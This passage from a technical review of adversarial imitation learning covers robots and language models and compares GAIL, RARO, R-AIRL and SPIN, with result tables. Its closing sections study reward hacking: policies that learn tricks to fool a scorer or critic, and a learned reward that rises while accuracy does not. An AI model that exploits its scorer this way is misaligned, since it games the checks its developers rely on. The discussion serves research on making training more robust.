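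They suggest a related reason for the change in the best reward. Suppose the learner has to spend 10% of its time in states that take up a millionth of the demonstrator's time. These states add about 0.07 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL's reward minimises, but about 1.15 to the KL divergence, which the log-ratio reward minimises. If the demonstrator never visits them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence barely changes but the KL divergence becomes infinite, so a bounded penalty is safer when the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly.

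According to *Physical AI* (2026), synthetic demonstrations from planning programs are smoother and more direct than those from human operators, while reinforcement learning may find strategies that no person would demonstrate. The survey also describes MimicGen, which turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new scenes, objects and robot arms. The new demonstrations keep the operators' habits as well as their skill, and they contain few examples of recovery because the system discards failed attempts.

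Human data isn't always harder to learn from than synthetic data. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a large pretrained robot model that cloned human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one that cloned the same number of successful synthetic episodes. Neither was trained against a discriminator, but the result also shows that human and synthetic data aren't interchangeable.

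### What newer remedies give up

Many later methods remove irrelevant differences from the discriminator's input. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) reduces videos of people to the positions of key points on the arm and tool, aligns these with the robot's arm, and adds a task reward. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) transforms pairs of successive video frames to imitate an event camera, which records changes in brightness. This reduces the effect of differences in appearance between the demonstrator's video and the learner's. But these methods may also remove information the task requires, such as the colour of a stationary object.

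A designer can also limit the discriminator to a few readable features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives its discriminator only eight numbers about a piece of text, including the text's length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anyone can inspect the weights and see, for example, whether the reward favours long answers. But the reward can't reflect anything those eight numbers don't measure.

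Without such limits, a discriminator can rely on superficial features. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue. The highest-scoring replies were a word followed by a question mark, and the lowest-scoring replies were only question marks. A few random token sequences also scored highly.

Causal methods are meant to remove misleading clues without hiding whole inputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe SeqCIL, a version of GAIL whose discriminator is trained to block "backdoor paths", correlations that arise because something else influences both the action and the outcome. Blocking them requires knowledge or assumptions about what causes what, just as TRAIL requires a choice of task-free images.

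Other methods rely less on the discriminator. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) paused a policy's training while its discriminator continued to learn, and found that the rewards still varied widely although the behaviour had not changed. It proposes using a reward from an energy-based generative model instead. Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, warn that adversarial training can lead a learner to copy its teacher even where the behaviour doesn't suit the situation. They first train a policy without a discriminator, then limit adversarial training to 10 rounds. Their learner outperformed its teacher in five standard simulated environments, but this doesn't show how well the method copes with human habits.

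High discriminator accuracy alone doesn't show that a reward is bad. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot model to imitate recordings from a stronger model. Their first discriminator took states and actions as input and soon reached about 99.8% accuracy, while the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Weakening the discriminator didn't help, and neither did limiting its input to the robot's joint positions. After they greatly increased the student's learning rate, a student trained with the joint-position discriminator reached 68.8% success, and a later run reached 76.6%. The early failures may therefore have come partly from slow learning, but the runs differed in too many ways to separate the causes.

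Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, tested a discriminator in a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which players move pegs with magnets to hit a ball. When they changed only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output, D, rose steadily as the peg got closer. D was responding to a relevant feature, but it rose only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the learner played poorly. The demonstrator, apparently a trained program, moved at up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis, while the learner could use commands of up to 1. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have relied on this difference alone, although its accuracy of 55–60% suggests that it did not separate the two players cleanly.

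The same benchmark includes 27 minutes of human play on a physical robot, and these recordings contain another false clue. The system did not record the players' commands, so the researchers reconstructed them from changes in the pegs' positions. The reconstructed actions can therefore almost be predicted from the pegs' measured velocities, and a learner could exploit this without learning to play. Sohm and colleagues removed the velocities when they trained their clones, so the clones weren't given the ball's speed either.

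## Language models trained on human text

A language model writes text one token at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. This training minimises the log loss, with each token as an action, so it is behavioural cloning of the writers. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller set of questions with good answers.

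The other methods also apply to language models. A model that learns to tell human answers from another model's answers is a discriminator. A task reward is available when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests.

### An environment that only appends

Text generation differs from driving or robotics mainly in its environment. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes each action as adding a token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and each state has only one possible history. The model can practise without a simulator or a robot and restart from any point in a recorded text. We can also treat a whole answer as a single action whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This stops being true when a user replies or a search engine returns results, because that text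 comes from outside the model.

A language model that can only append text can't delete a mistake. Swamy and colleagues point out that the usual argument for practice, that the learner discovers how to recover from its errors, doesn't obviously apply unless the model can backtrack. A model can backtrack in a weaker sense by writing that its last attempt was wrong and trying again. Published answers rarely include the author's failed attempts, so a model trained to imitate them sees few examples of this.

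### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained models to reason from questions and answers alone, without any recorded reasoning. Cloning is awkward here because many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them. Their method, RARO, uses adversarial imitation instead. One network plays two roles, a policy that reasons and then answers, and a critic that compares the policy's answer with the demonstrator's. Training repeats these steps:

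1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question.
2. The critic sees each answer next to the demonstrator's, reasons about the pair, and names one of them or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the demonstrator's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the network on both roles at once.

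These tie rewards, used for the mathematical tasks, make it worthwhile for the critic to name an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on one task from 41.3% to 38.6%, and showing the critic one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

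In the first task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. The second, DeepMath, consists of general mathematics problems, and in the third the model writes a poem that fits a short description. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers and with reinforcement learning on a checkable reward. The poetry row shows how often another model, GPT-5, chose the trained model's poem over the original.

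| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat supervised fine-tuning in every row and came close to training with the checkable reward on Countdown. It needed more training steps than the checkable reward did, because its critic has to be trained too. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is uneven, since that baseline learned to answer without reasoning. Allowing the baseline more tokens made no difference on Countdown, whereas RARO's score rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. A baseline that cloned reasoning written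 by the untrained model did not close the gap, scoring only 12.5% on Countdown.

RARO did not beat its demonstrators on any of these tasks. GPT-5 supplied the Countdown answers, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve, so its score is necessarily 100%. The DeepMath demonstrations are the reference answers. The demonstration poems came from the Poetry Foundation's collection, and the judge usually preferred them to RARO's.

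The reward also discourages the policy from beating the demonstrator. The critic is rewarded for identifying the demonstrator's answer, even if the policy's answer is better. A policy that wrote recognisably better poems than the published ones would therefore earn nothing once the critic had learned to tell the two apart. This matters less in mathematics, because a correct answer can tie with the demonstrator's.

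Through practice, the model learned the weaker kind of backtracking, which the demonstrations did not contain. On Countdown, it tried combinations, noted that a result was "too high" or "too low", and moved on to another.

### A critic for the reasoning itself

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, adapts AIRL to text. A critic estimates, at individual tokens, the probability D that the text so far is good reasoning. As in AIRL, the reward is log(D/(1 − D)).

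A critic trained to separate the demonstrator's text from the model's could rely on writing style. R-AIRL therefore trains the critic to separate good examples from bad ones, with both styles in each set. The good examples are the demonstrations and any of the model's attempts that reach the demonstrator's final answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and demonstrations that the researchers have deliberately corrupted, for example by changing a number.

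The researchers trained the critic on every token, on every fifteenth token or only on the last one. The table shows the share of test questions answered correctly with the last-token version, which was usually the best. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with solutions written by people. MMLU-Pro covers science and other subjects, and MedReason covers medicine, both with reasoning written by language models.

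| Dataset | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
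| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows, but by a wide margin only on GSM8K. Training with the checkable reward beat both methods in all nine. As with RARO, the demonstrations include the correct answers, so the models could at best match them.

Fanconi and colleagues' claim that their method learns from demonstrations without a verifier is only partly convincing. When the demonstrator's answer is correct, checking whether the model agrees with it is the same as checking whether the model is right, so the critic's labels contain something very close to a task reward. A smaller model scored 31% on GSM8K when trained without answer agreement and 56% with it. Corrupting the demonstrations as well made little difference to accuracy but made the reward depend less on format.

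The learned critic produces a score that supervised fine-tuning does not, and this score is useful for more than training. When the critic chose one of a model's 16 attempts at each question, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The critic could also help to find mistakes. In tests with one error inserted into otherwise correct reasoning, the best critic's sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, about 30 percentage points above chance.

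### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, has no separate critic. In each round, the current model answers the questions in a set of demonstrations. Training then produces a new model that raises the probability of the demonstrator's answers relative to the current model's. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that each round combines the two steps of adversarial imitation:

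1. Find a reward r under which the demonstrator's answers outscore the current model's.
2. Find the policy that maximises r minus β times its KL divergence from the current model.

The second step has an exact solution. If π_k is the current model, x the question and y an answer, the new policy π is proportional to π_k(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π_k(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the question.

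The first step compares two answers to the same question, so the last term cancels. We can therefore write the reward in terms of the new model's probabilities and train that model directly, which makes it both the policy and the discriminator. Suppose the current model gives the demonstrator's answer a probability of 0.02 and its own answer 0.04, and the new model gives both answers 0.03. With β = 1, the implied reward is ln 1.5 = 0.41 for the demonstrator's answer and ln 0.75 = −0.29 for the current model's.

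Like GAIL, SPIN stops improving the model once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrator's.

Whether SPIN improves on cloning is less clear. One version directly maximises the gap between the implied rewards of the human answer and the model's own answer, and Swamy and colleagues prove that its expected update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The two updates differ by one term, the average gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answers. Averaging weights each gradient by the answer's probability, which turns it into the gradient of the probability itself. Summed over all answers, these give the gradient of the total probability. Since the total is always 1, its gradient is zero. In practice the answers come from the model at the start of the round, so the term is exactly zero only at that point.

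The usual version of SPIN passes the gap through a logistic function, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its results are similar. Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 demonstrations and tested them on four general benchmarks. The table shows the average of the four scores after three rounds of self-play. In their variant, SPIF, the model is trained towards a fixed positive reward on the demonstrator's answers and a fixed negative reward on its own, so that rewards can't grow without limit.

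| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN is within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning for all three models. SPIF does better, but by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues also tested a close relative of SPIN, which did no better than supervised fine-tuning on Countdown and worse on DeepMath. The benchmarks in the table use different questions from those the demonstrators answered, so they can't show whether a model outperforms the demonstrators.

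### Why reinforcement learning helps at all

The same puzzle arises when people compare answers instead of writing them. Offline methods use these preferences to adjust the language model directly, so that it gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Online methods first train a reward model on the preferences, with the same loss that T-REX uses for rankings, and then train the language model on that reward by reinforcement learning. Online methods usually do better, which is odd because neither the reward model nor the answers sampled from the language model add any information to the preferences.

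Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that are log-probabilities of some policy, fitting it is the same problem as fitting the policy offline. The best reward for an answer is then ln π(answer), where π is the offline solution. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus produces a policy proportional to exp(reward), and since exp(ln π) = π, this is the offline policy. A smaller entropy bonus would sharpen that policy, as a lower sampling temperature does.

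The proof assumes perfect optimisation, so any practical advantage has to come from how hard each problem is to solve. Swamy and colleagues suggest that on many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. In Countdown, four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, choice of operations and placement of brackets, but checking one takes a single calculation, such as confirming that 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) is 24. A simple rule for judging needs fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

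To test the competing explanations, the researchers trained models to summarise text from human preferences. They used the same optimiser for online and offline training, and trained the reward model on the same data and from the same starting point as the offline policy. The reward model was the same network with one extra layer, so if it was simpler, that was because of what it had to learn rather than its size. The results counted against three explanations: that online training just stays closer to the original model, that sampling from the current model makes optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. The researchers say they can't conclusively rule these out, but they found the least evidence against the explanation based on the gap between judging text and generating it.

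This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. RARO's results offer a separate check, since Cai and colleagues chose Countdown because its answers are easy to verify and DeepMath because verifying an answer can require solving the problem. With the smallest model, the checkable reward beat supervised fine-tuning by 17.0 points on Countdown and 15.2 on DeepMath. The learned critic achieved 81% of that gain on Countdown but only 37% on DeepMath, as the hypothesis would predict.

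But the critic's share on DeepMath rose to 64% with the largest model, so practice against a learned critic still helped a lot where judging was hard. Seeing the demonstrator's answer may have made judging easier for the critic. Some of the gain must also come from letting the model reason before it answers, which does not depend on the critic.

### The divergence penalty as a hybrid reward

When developers train a language model on a task reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

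objective = average task reward − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The log-ratio imitation reward has an average of −KL(π, π_E). If the reference model is a perfect clone of the demonstrator, dividing the hybrid reward by 1 − λ therefore gives this objective, with β = λ/(1 − λ) as before. A β of 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and a β of 0.1 to λ = 0.09. As in the earlier calculation, training can multiply the probability of an answer by at most exp(reward range/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this cap is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

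In practice the reference model is an imperfect clone, and has often had other training. The penalty can also be too small to matter. RARO set β to 0.001, which makes the cap e^1000.

### A limit to remove, or a safeguard

One view is that the pull towards the demonstrator is a handicap. If a program can check the answer, a model should be free to find solutions nobody has written down. The other view is that the pull is useful, because scorers have flaws and a model that maximises a flawed score will exploit them. Christiano's point that a perfect copy never does anything the person wouldn't do supports the second view.

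An example shows what each view gets right. Suppose a clone answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts and produces a trick that fools the scorer once in a million. The scorer gives 1 for a correct answer, 2 for the trick and 0 for anything else. The table shows what the best policy does for different values of β.

| β | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
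| 0.2 | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.15 | 41.6% | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

The model hardly improves on the clone when the penalty is strong, and almost always cheats when it is weak. The penalty treats rare good answers and rare bad ones alike, and no value of β makes the model answer correctly much more than a third of the time.

Better demonstrations change this. If the clone answers correctly once in 10 attempts and everything else stays the same, a β of about 0.15 gives correct answers 98% of the time. The safeguard therefore reduces performance only slightly when good behaviour is common in the demonstrations and cheating is rare. It reduces performance much more when the goal is a solution that the demonstrators almost never found, which is where a task reward could help most.

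Models do exploit their scorers in practice. RARO normally trains its critic on a mixture of new and old answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the old ones, the policy learned to cycle through strategies for fooling the critic, which kept forgetting the earlier ones. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing widely, and eventually the critic constantly declared ties. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning, so the exploitation eliminated the benefit of adversarial training. The full method's better critic prevented this, since the divergence penalty was far too weak to help.

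R-AIRL showed a milder form of the problem. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out questions did not, most often when the critic scored every token. On GSM8K, one model reached 38.4% accuracy when the critic scored every token and 85.8% when it scored only the last token.

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in robotics. It trains a robot policy on a discriminator's reward minus β times the squared distance between the policy's action and one proposed by a model of the demonstrator. It includes the penalty because the learned reward can be wrong in states far from the demonstrations. The paper reports that the reward and penalty together perform better than either alone.

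A divergence penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how harmful it is. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a sentence about a medicine may add very little to the penalty if the clone was unsure which word to use. Human text also contains plenty of cheating and flattery, so a trick that fools the scorer may not be rare among the clone's answers. If the clone in the example used the trick as often as it answered correctly, the penalty would give no protection. The trick earns the higher reward, so it would be more common than the correct answer at every value of β.
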